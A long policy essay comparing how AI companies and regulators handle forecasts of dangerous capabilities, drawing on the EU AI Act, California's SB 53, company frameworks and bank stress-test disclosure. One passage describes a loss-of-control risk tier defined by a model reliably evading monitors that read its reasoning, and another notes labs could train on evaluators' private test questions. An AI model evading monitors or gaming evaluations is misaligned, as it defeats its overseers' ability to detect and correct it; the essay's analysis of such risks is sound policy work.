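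The AI Office has had its enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the office can demand information, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the market, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a proposal to delay other parts of the AI Act doesn't directly affect these powers.

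The European Commission relied on technical dialogues with the companies for a year before its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. The requests included extra questions on Article 55 for developers of the most advanced models, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026) lists the subjects in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. They include how the companies have changed their risk assessments and whether new models are harder to monitor, but not expected dates.

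For timelines, the Commission's power to demand information may matter more than the fines for breaking the main rules. The Code is voluntary, so a weak estimate in a framework is not an offense in itself. But under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a company that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. If the AI Office formally asked Northgate for the forecasts its security team uses, and Northgate sent a blander set, it would risk a fine. This is probably the strongest European protection against a company giving the regulator a different forecast from the one it uses internally.

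The AI Office would have to ask, though, because a framework leaves out much of what the office needs to judge a plan. A framework must contain the dates and a general description of the safeguards for each tier, but it doesn't have to include how long those safeguards take to build. Company leaders must ensure that safety teams have enough staff, money and computing power, but the company doesn't have to report the amounts.

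Model reports fill part of this gap by describing in general terms how a company plans to develop its model over the next six months, how its future models may differ, and which new safeguards it intends to add. Updates are normally due every six months for a company's most capable models. That may be enough to check a software filter, but it helps less with a two-year security project.

Checking whether the answers are true is harder still. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain warn that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Pour Demain has also found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate, according to Lawfare, and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Forecasts would be among the hardest declarations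 to verify, since they rest largely on private evidence.

### What American law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026 and relies on publication much more than the Code does. Developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must post a safety framework on their websites and comply with it. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but must say what kind of information they removed and why. In Europe, companies give the full document to the regulator and at most a summary to the public.

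A California framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, applies safeguards, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of using them internally. None of the ten is an estimate of when a model will reach a threshold. Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months, but the summaries don't have to include expected dates.

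California's requirements could come to cover forecasts indirectly. One of the ten subjects, which METR quotes in its revised draft, is how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices." If estimating timelines became a recognized standard, perhaps because enough companies were doing it for the AI Office, companies would have to describe their approach to it in their California frameworks, but they could do so without publishing a date.

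New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's law closely and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. The act doesn't require a forecast either.

The 2026 federal testing framework is voluntary and gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Since those models already exist, the framework has no obvious role for forecasts. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't rule out that officials also ask companies what they expect next.

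SB 53 matters more for forecasts that companies choose to publish. It forbids developers of frontier models to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they are following their own frameworks. Neither rule covers a statement made in good faith that was reasonable under the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

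Suppose Northgate publishes 2029 as the date it expects a dangerous cyber capability, and the capability arrives in 2027. If its forecasters believed the 2029 date and had reasonable grounds for it, the good-faith exception should protect the company. If they expected 2027 and management chose the later date to reassure people, the statement could well be misleading, and the company's internal forecasts would be the evidence. An internal plan built around 2027 would not prove dishonesty by itself, since a company can plan for an earlier date than it forecasts. Northgate could protect itself by stating whether the published date is a forecast or a planning assumption. It could also avoid the problem by publishing no date, which SB 53 allows and a cautious lawyer might well recommend.

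## What the companies have published

Most AI companies publish no expected date, as SB 53 allows. Anthropic has published the earliest date it thinks automated research could arrive. OpenAI has a public target date for building an automated researcher, and researchers at Google DeepMind have published a year along with the assumptions behind their safety work. None of these dates comes with a probability.

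### Anthropic's date and the safeguards attached to it

Anthropic's "as soon as early 2027" statement covers more than AI research. In its roadmap, Anthropic also names energy, robotics and weapons development as fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. The statement could come true if models dramatically sped up work in one of these fields, or if they fully automated all of them. Anthropic doesn't say how far apart it expects these two events to be. For now it tests only for AI research, which probably suits its models best and is easier to assess.

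Unusually, Anthropic also lists what it expects to have in place by then. The list includes two experimental security projects, one on doing research in isolated environments and one on proving that an output came from the right model. It also includes automated systems for attacking the company's own safeguards and investigating misuse, close monitoring of all internal AI development, regular audits of its models' behavior, and a policy plan for governments. By October 2026 Anthropic considered the security experiments, the attack system and the policy plan broadly done. The monitoring and the misuse investigations were due on January 1, 2027.

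This list falls short of what Anthropic thinks the danger requires. In its scaling policy, Anthropic recommends that any developer at this threshold be able to argue strongly that even teams backed by leading states couldn't use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe. It says this would probably take security at about SL4, the fourth of five levels defined by the research organization RAND. For the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete projects that explore such security. It has published which safeguards it expects to have by early 2027, but not when it expects to have the ones it recommends.

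*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading of the policy that introduced the roadmap, calls the roadmap "mostly very high level," with some good details and some aspirational goals on long timelines. That description seems fair for the safeguards, and the capability date has even less supporting detail.

The roadmap has a second, vaguer date. Under the heading "Potential advances in the next few months," Anthropic says it is watching for models that could help expert teams make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. If it finds one, it will extend its current protections to more uses and send policy leaders recommendations for detecting such threats early. But Anthropic used the same heading in its May 2026 version, and the passage just before it is still dated February 22. The "next few months" are over if counted from February, but run into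 2027 if counted from October.

In February 2026, Anthropic also warned that a threshold was close, saying it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out confidently that its models had crossed the one it then used for automating entry-level AI research. This was useful to anyone following the company closely, but Anthropic didn't give a date.

Anthropic was more definite in March 2025, when it said in its recommendations for the US government's AI Action Plan that it expected powerful AI, with intellectual abilities matching those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. "We expect" makes that a forecast, unlike the later wording, "plausible, as soon as". The two statements describe different capabilities, so the softer wording doesn't show that Anthropic has lost confidence. Readers could tell whether it has if the company published a probability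 for each.

### What Anthropic redacts

Anthropic says it cuts material from the public roadmap mainly to protect sensitive intellectual property and to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the full text.

Neither reason obviously applies to a probability published on its own. An attacker might learn something from a near date listed beside unfinished protections, but Anthropic already publishes both.

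The rules for Anthropic's risk reports are stricter. The company must disclose the existence of every redaction in a public risk report, and it aims to give a brief reason for each. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version. When Anthropic brings in an outside reviewer under the policy, the reviewer sees everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons, and then comments publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

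The policy has no such rules for the roadmap, beyond saying that Anthropic will publish it in redacted form. Readers therefore can't tell whether Anthropic removed a probability from the sentence about early 2027 or never wrote one.

Anthropic's policy also does not require a risk report to include an expected date. The closest requirement applies when Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' models are dangerous too. The company must then discuss how its "current and future model capabilities" compare with those of competitors. That would be hard to do well without a forecast, though the company could redact the discussion.

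### OpenAI's targets

In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company had internal goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He wrote that OpenAI might "totally fail" to meet them, but that being open about them was in the public interest because the potential effects were so large.

His reasoning applies at least as well to forecasts as to targets. If the public should know that OpenAI is trying to automate AI research by March 2028, it should presumably also know how likely OpenAI thinks it is to succeed.

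OpenAI came nearer to a forecast the next month. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), it said it expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. It based these expectations on its own research progress. But "more significant" could describe many outcomes, and a discovery is not one of the capability levels at which OpenAI's safety rules call for new protections.

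In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its first target. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman's post had not included a definition, so outsiders had no agreed test to apply when the deadline came. The words "under human direction" matter because, over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

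Chen (2026) writes in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* that OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. The company reports "strong progress" toward this goal, again without giving a probability.

OpenAI makes an openly political argument that people need to understand the "likely future trajectory" of frontier AI to have a say in how it develops. It wants the law to require companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement, and it promises to keep reporting even if the law doesn't require it. These reports would show the public how far a company has come, but a future trajectory also includes where the company is likely to be next year.

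### What OpenAI's progress reports add

The November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), gives outsiders more information. In October, OpenAI's agents completed without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the results were uneven. Agents succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of the coding tasks for the systems that run finished models.

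The odds of success on a two-to-four-hour task nearly tripled in seven months, from about 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept growing at that rate for the 17 months to March 2028, agents would complete about 92% of such tasks unaided.

But an automated researcher would also have to choose a promising question and pursue it for months, and the 92% figure is little evidence of that ability. OpenAI cautions that the overall pace of progress probably won't match its individual measurements, because computing power and the tasks that are hardest to automate become the bottlenecks. Its staff must have a view on how these factors affect the timeline, since they chose March 2028 and still think they are on course.

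The target also has no safeguards attached. OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it will slow down or stop if it can't make its systems safe enough. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for a voluntary industry slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Meeting the March 2028 target may therefore depend partly on safety work for which OpenAI has published no schedule.

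### OpenAI's frameworks

OpenAI keeps its dates and its safety rules in separate documents. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two main capability levels. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and models at the Critical level also need them during development. The framework's line on timing gives no date: "We are on the cusp of systems that can do new science" (quoted in Buntz, 2025, *OpenAI framework*).

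For self-improvement, the Critical level in that version is fully automated AI research. One sign would be a sustained period in which OpenAI makes a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI is targeting for March 2028 might reach this level or stop just short of it. If it would reach Critical, the target date is also, in effect, a deadline for having Critical safeguards ready. OpenAI hasn't said which outcome it expects.

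On May 28, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as both its California framework and the public summary of its European one. It sets three risk tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. It publishes no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls OpenAI's approach to that risk exploratory. It gives no date for reaching any higher tier, although the Code requires OpenAI to give the AI Office estimates of these dates.

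Readers can't fill the gap with the March 2028 target, because OpenAI might well build an automated researcher without reaching the middle tier for loss of control. A model in that tier is about as useful as a human expert on long, complex tasks, which seems to fit an automated researcher, but it must also be able to evade detection reliably, including by monitors that read its reasoning.

The top cyber tier covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, which is also how the *Preparedness Framework* defines its Critical cyber level. On August 7, ten weeks after publishing the new framework, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level. The people who defend critical systems could have used even a rough estimate in May of when a model might reach that level. The full European framework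 may have contained one, but they couldn't read it.

OpenAI responded by restricting Astra to more secure research environments. In the following week, researchers used 59% less computing power for experiments on Astra-class models, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI could act this quickly because the secure environments already existed.

### Google DeepMind's assumptions

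Google doesn't say when it expects capabilities to arrive in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, though its alert thresholds depend on an assumed rate of progress. Google does say that its approach may change as it gains insight into the "projected capabilities of future frontier models." This suggests that someone at Google is making projections, but the framework doesn't include them.

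Google DeepMind's researchers have been more open. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues set out the assumptions behind their safety research and argue for each. They assume that AI will keep advancing mainly through more computing power, more data and better algorithms, and that its abilities won't stop at the human level. They are highly uncertain about dates but find it plausible that by 2030 an AI system will match the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks.

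Because the time left is uncertain and may be short, the paper favors safeguards that a company could put in place quickly at any point. It therefore concentrates on methods that fit into the way labs already train models. In effect, the aim is to shorten the lead time rather than predict the date. That works better for changes to training or monitoring than for slow projects such as secure data centers.

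Shah and colleagues also assume there will be no large, sudden jumps in general ability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. Gradual progress would let researchers test their methods on today's models and notice problems before they become severe.

But the assumption is about inputs, not time. Suppose every tenfold increase in inputs adds 10 points to a model's score. If inputs grow tenfold every two years, the model gains 5 points a year. If AI research assistants help inputs grow tenfold every six months, it gains 20 points a year. Progress is equally continuous in both cases, but a safety team has a quarter of the time to react in the second. The paper acknowledges that AI could speed up research in this way and leave very little time to notice and fix problems.

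This is the clearest published reasoning about timing from any of these companies. But it is a research paper, and Google's framework doesn't commit the company to planning for 2030. Readers have to turn to interviews for a probability. In 2023, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, personally estimated a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2028.

### Meta, xAI and Shanghai AI Laboratory

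Companies' safety frameworks rarely include dates by which they expect their models to become dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares companies' policies and finds nine elements that many of them share. The one on timing covers only when and how often companies test their models.

Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework describes catastrophic outcomes the company wants to prevent and judges how much a model would contribute to each. Under the framework, Meta won't release a model that reaches the "high" risk level until safeguards reduce the risk, and it stops developing a model that reaches the "critical" level if it can't reduce the risk. The framework gives no dates for when Meta expects models to reach these levels. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote vaguely in July 2025 that superintelligence was "now in sight."

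xAI, now part of SpaceX, published a Risk Management Framework in August 2025 with some unusually precise numbers. One is that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about dangerous subjects. Another is that they should lie less than half the time on a test of honesty. These limits apply to models that xAI is about to release, so they need no forecast.

xAI's founder, Elon Musk, has given dates more freely. He wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, and he has since given later dates. Because xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, the AI Office should now have a more formal estimate.

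Shanghai AI Laboratory published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization. The framework defines "red lines" that models must not cross and "yellow lines" that give early warning, much like Google's alert thresholds, but it doesn't estimate when a model will reach either.

### What "plausible" leaves out

Anthropic and the DeepMind researchers both used the word "plausible," which has no agreed numerical meaning. US intelligence analysts use a published scale that defines "likely" as a 55% to 80% chance but doesn't include "plausible."

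Anthropic rates its confidence in its own work. Its archive of past goals shows that it was "highly confident" of finishing a report on data retention, but only moderately confident of using research on its models' inner workings to audit their behavior. Readers can compare these ratings with the results. The data retention report, for example, was three days early. Anthropic could rate its capability date in the same way.

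The early 2027 date for automated research can hardly be proved wrong, because it was only called "plausible". That description could still stand if 2027 and 2028 passed without automated research. If a company instead gave ten separate events a 30% chance each, readers could score its forecasts by checking whether about three of them happened. OpenAI's target for March 2028 can also be checked, because the company will either meet it or miss it.

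The two statements also describe opposite ends of a period. Anthropic's "as soon as early 2027" gives only the start of its range, which helps with deciding when to begin urgent work but not with planning several years of spending. "By 2030" gives only an end point, so a reader can't tell whether 2027 would surprise the DeepMind team.

The wording can also stay the same when the forecast changes. Anthropic used the same sentence about early 2027 in May and October 2026. Suppose its forecasters had put the chance of automated research by March 2027 at 10% in May and 40% in October. The sentence would have been accurate both times, even though anyone responsible for a safeguard would want to know about that increase.

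Finally, a date can depend on the company's own choices. Anthropic has paused the general release of new models, and OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks after a security incident in July. Readers need to know whether a date assumes that development continues at full speed, and whether a company expects to reach a capability in, say, early 2027 only because it doesn't plan to wait for its safeguards.

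The table below compares what the companies have said in their own documents. It leaves out statements from interviews and executives' posts, except for OpenAI's targets, which the company has since adopted in its reports.

| Company | Date | Probability | Stated reasoning | Link to a named safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Automated research "as soon as early 2027" | None | Almost none for the date itself | Yes, a list of safeguards it expects to have by then |
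| OpenAI | Target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher | None | Measurements of progress so far, but no forecast from them | None tied to the date |
| Google DeepMind | Powerful AI plausible by 2030, in a research paper only | None | Yes, argued assumptions about inputs, speed and continuity | Only a general preference for safeguards that are quick to apply |
| Meta (2025 framework) | None | None | None on timing | Safeguards depend on risk level, not on a date |
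| xAI (2025 framework) | None | None | None on timing | Safeguards depend on test results, not on a date |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (2025 framework) | None | None | None on timing | Safeguards depend on yellow and red lines, not on a date |

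## What bank stress tests and loan-loss forecasts show about disclosure

AI companies that publish a date don't say how likely it is or what it means for their spending. Comparable figures for large banks have been public for years. American supervisors publish estimates of how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession. Banks that follow international accounting rules disclose in their accounts the economic forecasts they used to estimate loan losses. Economists have studied the supervisors' stress tests far more closely, but the loan-loss figures are more like a timeline assumption because each bank makes its own forecast.

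### From a recession to a capital requirement

A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left if it sold its assets and paid its debts. When borrowers default, the loss reduces the bank's capital, and a bank that runs out of capital is insolvent. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, tests large banks every year to help ensure that they could keep lending in a severe recession (*Final Scenarios for the Board's 2026 Supervisory Stress Test*, 2026).

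The Fed's stress tests start with a hypothetical scenario. In the 2026 test of 32 banks, unemployment peaked at 10%, house prices fell about 30% and commercial property prices fell 39%, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests* notes that the Fed emphasized that its scenarios are not forecasts.

The Fed then feeds the scenario and each bank's data into 21 models, which it describes in a long rule proposal, *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025). Some models estimate loan losses, and others estimate trading losses or the income the bank would still earn. Together they project the bank's capital over nine quarters. The Fed assumes that the bank's balance sheet doesn't change in that time, so a bank can't pass by cutting back on lending.

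The projection sets the bank's stress capital buffer, the extra capital it must hold above the basic minimum:

buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio) + one year of planned dividends

All of these are percentages of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total that gives riskier assets more weight. The buffer must be at least 2.5%.

Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $120 billion of capital, a ratio of 12%. In the stress scenario it loses $70 billion and earns $40 billion, so its capital falls to $90 billion and its ratio drops three percentage points to 9%. Planned dividends of $6 billion add another 0.6 points, which makes the buffer 3.6%. Adding the basic minimum of 4.5% brings the requirement to 8.1%, or $81 billion of capital, before any surcharge for the very largest banks. Every extra $10 billion of projected losses would raise that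 requirement by $10 billion, which is why banks care so much about the details of the scenario and the models.

AI companies' safety frameworks have no equivalent of the last step. A company may name a dangerous capability and even a date for it, but no formula converts that date into an amount of work the company must have finished.

### The tests of 2009, 2010 and 2011

The first American stress test took place during a panic. According to Liberty Street Economics (2011), a New York Fed blog, investors in early 2009 didn't know which banks held the worst assets or how the government would treat a bank that ran short of capital. Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, was at the Treasury then, and writes in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) that investors "assumed the worst" when they lacked reliable information.

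Supervisors tested the 19 largest institutions and published the scenario, the basic method and each bank's result. Ten banks were short of capital by a total of $75 billion. Nine raised private money within the six months allowed, and the government put more money into the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC. Bank shares recovered after the results came out, and the price of insuring against a large bank's default fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis.

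European supervisors tried the same thing in July 2010 and again in July 2011, with much less success.

| Test | Banks tested | Banks short of capital | Total shortfall | Later failures among banks that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2009 | 19 | 10 | $75 billion | None |
| Europe, 2010 | 91 | 7 | €3.5 billion | Allied Irish Banks, which the Irish state took over in December 2010 |
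| Europe, 2011 | 90 | 8 | €2.5 billion | Dexia, broken up in October 2011, and Bankia, nationalized in May 2012 |

Dexia passed its stress test with a capital ratio of 10.4% in the bad scenario, more than twice the pass mark of 5%. Less than three months later, governments had to break it up.

Neither European scenario assumed that a eurozone government would default, which was the danger investors feared most. The 2010 test also counted losses on government bonds only where banks held them for trading, which excluded most of their holdings. When a scenario is mild, the published results can make a weak bank look strong.

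In 2009 the US government also stood ready to supply capital that banks couldn't raise, so supervisors could announce a bad result without starting a run on the bank. Barr thinks this backstop "played a big role" in the test's success. Europe had no common fund for its banks, which gave supervisors a reason to avoid identifying failing banks they couldn't rescue. The contrast between the 2009 test and the European tests therefore reflects the better US plan for handling bad results as well as any difference in disclosure.

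The 2011 test did have two useful effects. Banks raised about €50 billion in the months before the results, probably partly because they knew a public test was coming. Without that money, 20 of them would have been short of capital instead of eight. Supervisors also published around 3,000 figures for each bank, including its holdings of each government's bonds, so analysts who found the scenario too mild could apply their own loss estimates for Greek or Italian debt and recalculate each bank's capital.

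An AI company would repeat the approach of the 2010 test if it published only a comfortably late date for the danger and a list of safeguards that will be ready by then. If it also published how long each safeguard takes to build, a reader who expected the danger two years earlier could rework the plan using that date, much as the analysts did in 2011.

### What investors learned from the results

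Share prices are one way to tell whether a published result contained any news. In 2010, Morgan, Peristiani and Savino, in *The information value of the stress test and bank opacity*, used them to study the American test of the year before. Their method, an event study, compares a share's actual return around an announcement with the return that the wider market would lead one to expect:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

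If a bank's shares usually move 1.2 times as much as the market, and the market rises 2%, the expected return is 2.4%. If the shares fall 1% instead, the abnormal return is −3.4%, and investors have probably learned something bad about that bank.

Morgan and colleagues found that investors had largely worked out for themselves which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Among banks with the same shortfall that investors seemed to expect, those with larger actual shortfalls had worse abnormal returns.

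Readers of AI companies' safety plans are in a similar position. They know roughly what Anthropic expects but not how likely it is, and the 2009 evidence suggests that readers can learn something new from a number even when they already know the general direction.

*Evaluating the information in the Federal Reserve stress tests* (2017), by Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner, examined the 2009 test and later ones. An ordinary event study can miss information because it averages gains and losses. If one bank's shares rise 3% and another's fall 3%, the average is zero. The paper therefore measured the size of each price movement, regardless of direction. By that measure, prices moved significantly more than usual when results came out, and trading volume was also higher. The effect seemed to be larger for riskier banks and those with more debt. The paper found no sign that the published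 results had discouraged private analysts from doing their own research.

Other studies are less encouraging. Heitz and Wheeler describe the findings on how informative American and European test announcements were as mixed. Their own study covers smaller banks, with assets of $10 billion to $50 billion, which reported their own results on different days. This makes it easier to separate the effect of a bank's news from that of other market events.

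Price movements also don't show that disclosure made any bank safer. The Fed's proposal cites research on European tests that attributes the reduction in banks' risk-taking more to supervisors' scrutiny than to publication. If that holds for AI, a regulator who sees the forecasts and asks hard questions about them may achieve much of what advocates expect from publication. But bank supervisors have large staffs and can stop dividends, and the AI Office so far has much less staff and power.

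### The fight over the Fed's models and scenarios

Even Barr, the main opponent of further disclosure, wants the Fed to keep publishing each bank's results. The dispute is over how much banks should know before the test.

The results mattered more from 2020, when the Fed began using them to set each bank's buffer directly. A bank's requirement could then change every year because of models it could see only in outline. In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would open the models and scenarios to public comment. Banking groups sued soon afterward, arguing that the scenarios should go through the same comment process as other rules, according to American Banker's *Fed proposes averaging stress test results over 2 years*. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, favored the change but complained that the Fed had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable" (*Statement on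 Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, 2025).

In October 2025 the Fed published the proposal, along with the equations, variables and coefficients of its models. It also proposed to invite comment on the scenarios every year, and to answer substantive comments on any important model change before implementing it. It argued that banks could plan better, academics and analysts would find mistakes, and investors would understand the results. Christopher Waller, another governor, stressed fairness in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), arguing that rules that affect how much credit banks can provide need to be transparent enough for people to see how the Fed calculates them. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that the groups that had sued welcomed public review of the models.

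The Fed accepted that banks might use the information to game the test, and it proposed changing some dates to make this harder. It had been testing each bank's balance sheet as of December 31. Under the proposal it would use September 30, a date before it publishes the scenarios, so banks could no longer rearrange their balance sheets after seeing them. The figures would, however, be three months older. For trading losses, the Fed would choose a date from a whole year instead of a five-month window, which would make it harder for a bank to look safe on the date chosen.

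Barr voted against the proposal and gave an example of what he feared. In the late 2010s, some banks bought short-term protection against a deep recession much like the one in the test. It was cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and it cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the banks would have had to keep renewing it at prices they couldn't afford, so it would not have protected them.

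*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) makes ten objections, including that banks would complain about models that overestimated their losses and keep quiet about models that underestimated them, so requirements would only move down. Banks would also invest less in their own risk management and manage to the Fed's models instead. They might crowd into assets for which those models projected low losses, and then get into trouble at the same time. Slow public reviews would keep the Fed from updating its models as risks changed. Barr has compared this to the stress tests that supervisors used for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two American mortgage giants. Those tests had become formulaic and missed the risks building up before 2008.

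He also calculated that three groups of new models would have made banks' projected capital look about $115 billion higher. The Fed proposed these model changes at the same time as disclosure, but it could have published its old models unchanged, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of disclosure. The Fed also expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of the increase. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because the new revenue model relies on banks' own estimates of some income and expenses, which gives banks a reason to make those estimates more optimistic.

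In February 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) adopted final scenarios much like the ones it had proposed, though it reduced the shocks to certain securities and commodities, according to a memo by its staff. It also kept banks' existing buffers until 2027 so that it could first take comments on the models into account. Barr (2026) dissented again, writing in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* that the freeze left buffers at "outdated levels" and that other changes to the models had weakened the test.

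*Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the banks' combined capital fell by less in the June test than in any other since the 2020 reform. Barr's critics could take this as a sign that banks were healthy, and Barr as a sign that the test was easier. The result is weak evidence for or against gaming, because the frozen buffers gave banks much less to gain from doing well.

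The Fed adopted the rules on September 30, 2026 by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Barr voted against them. The rules largely follow the proposals, according to the Chinese-language news report *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (鲍). The Fed will take comments every year on the scenarios and on important changes to the models. From 2028 it will also average each bank's last two results, and it expects the reforms to cut the yearly swings in capital requirements by about half. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, called the test an increasingly hollow exercise and wanted the Fed to stop using it to set capital requirements.

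Barr had suggested something similar in his 2025 speech. He would set buffers by a fixed rule and keep the stress test to identify risks, using models the Fed could change at any time. His reasoning applies to AI forecasts too. If a company's obligations depend directly on the date it gives, it will choose the date with those obligations in mind. If the date is mainly used in discussions with a regulator, the company can be more candid, but the regulator has less power to act on what it learns.

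### When secrecy helps and when it backfires

Economists have tried to work out when a supervisor should keep information secret. Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra took up the question in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results Be Disclosed?*, which also appears as an appendix to the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Capital Study Report* (2014). They accept that publishing results gives investors information they couldn't get elsewhere and can make banks more careful, but they describe four ways it could do harm.

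Disclosure can prevent banks from insuring each other against losses. Suppose two banks each have 10 of capital, and everyone knows that one of them will lose 16, but not which. If they agree in advance to split the loss, each loses 8 and both survive. If a supervisor first publishes which bank will take the loss, the other has no reason to agree, and the unlucky bank fails.

Publication can also push a bank to choose what looks good in the test over better long-term investments. It can make investors overreact because each expects the others to sell. It can also discourage traders from doing their own research, so supervisors can learn less from market prices. Flannery and his colleagues looked for a related effect among analysts and didn't find it.

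Some of these drawbacks apply to AI more than others. Labs don't insure each other's losses, so the insurance problem has no close parallel, but they do face similar pressure to look good. A lab that has published a date for one capability might focus on the safeguards that readers can compare with that date, and neglect a danger for which it has published nothing. Outside forecasters could also copy the labs' dates, leaving fewer independent forecasts.

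In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023), Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams ask whether a supervisor should show banks the model it will use to test them. Banks game the model if they can see it, but may avoid useful lending for fear of failing if they can't.

A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose a bank gains 4 if it makes risky loans and passes the test, loses 6 if it makes them and fails, and gets nothing if it avoids them. If it can't see the model, it will make the loans only when it thinks its chance of passing is above 60%, because at 60% the expected gain (0.6 × 4 = 2.4) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 6 = 2.4).

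| Loans | Chance of passing | Expected result if the model is secret | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans whose risk the model might miss | 30% | −3 | Avoids them |
| Useful loans, fairly predictable test | 80% | +2 | Makes them |
| Useful loans, unpredictable test | 50% | −1 | Avoids them |

When the loans are bad, keeping the model secret prevents gaming. A bank that could read the model and see that it missed the loans' risk would make them and collect its payoff of 4. When the loans are useful and the test is fairly predictable, secrecy does no harm. But if the bank has only an even chance of passing, secrecy makes it too cautious, and its customers go without credit.

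The supervisor can fix this by making the test easy enough that the bank's chance of passing rises above 60%. But an easier test also lets through some loans that it should have caught. Leitner and Williams show that revealing part of the model can therefore be better, for instance when a capital shortage would do little damage.

In AI, the closest thing to the Fed's secret model would be an evaluator's private test questions, or the method a regulator uses to decide whether a safety plan is good enough. A lab that knew these in advance could train its model on the questions or write its plan to fit the method, so there is a good case for keeping some of them secret. That case doesn't apply to a lab's own forecast, because the lab already knows it and hiding it from the public wouldn't prevent any gaming by the lab.

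### Who writes the scenario

In a bank stress test, the Fed sets the recession scenario, builds the models and calculates how much capital the bank must hold. An AI company, by contrast, makes its own forecast and also writes the commitment that outsiders would compare with it. If its security upgrade is running six months late, it can get back on schedule by moving the expected date of the danger six months later.

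Barr's worry about the revenue model shows that this problem isn't unique to AI. When a requirement depends on an estimate by the company that has to meet it, the company has a reason to skew the estimate in its favor. Publishing the estimate doesn't remove that reason, but it leaves a record people can later compare with what happened.

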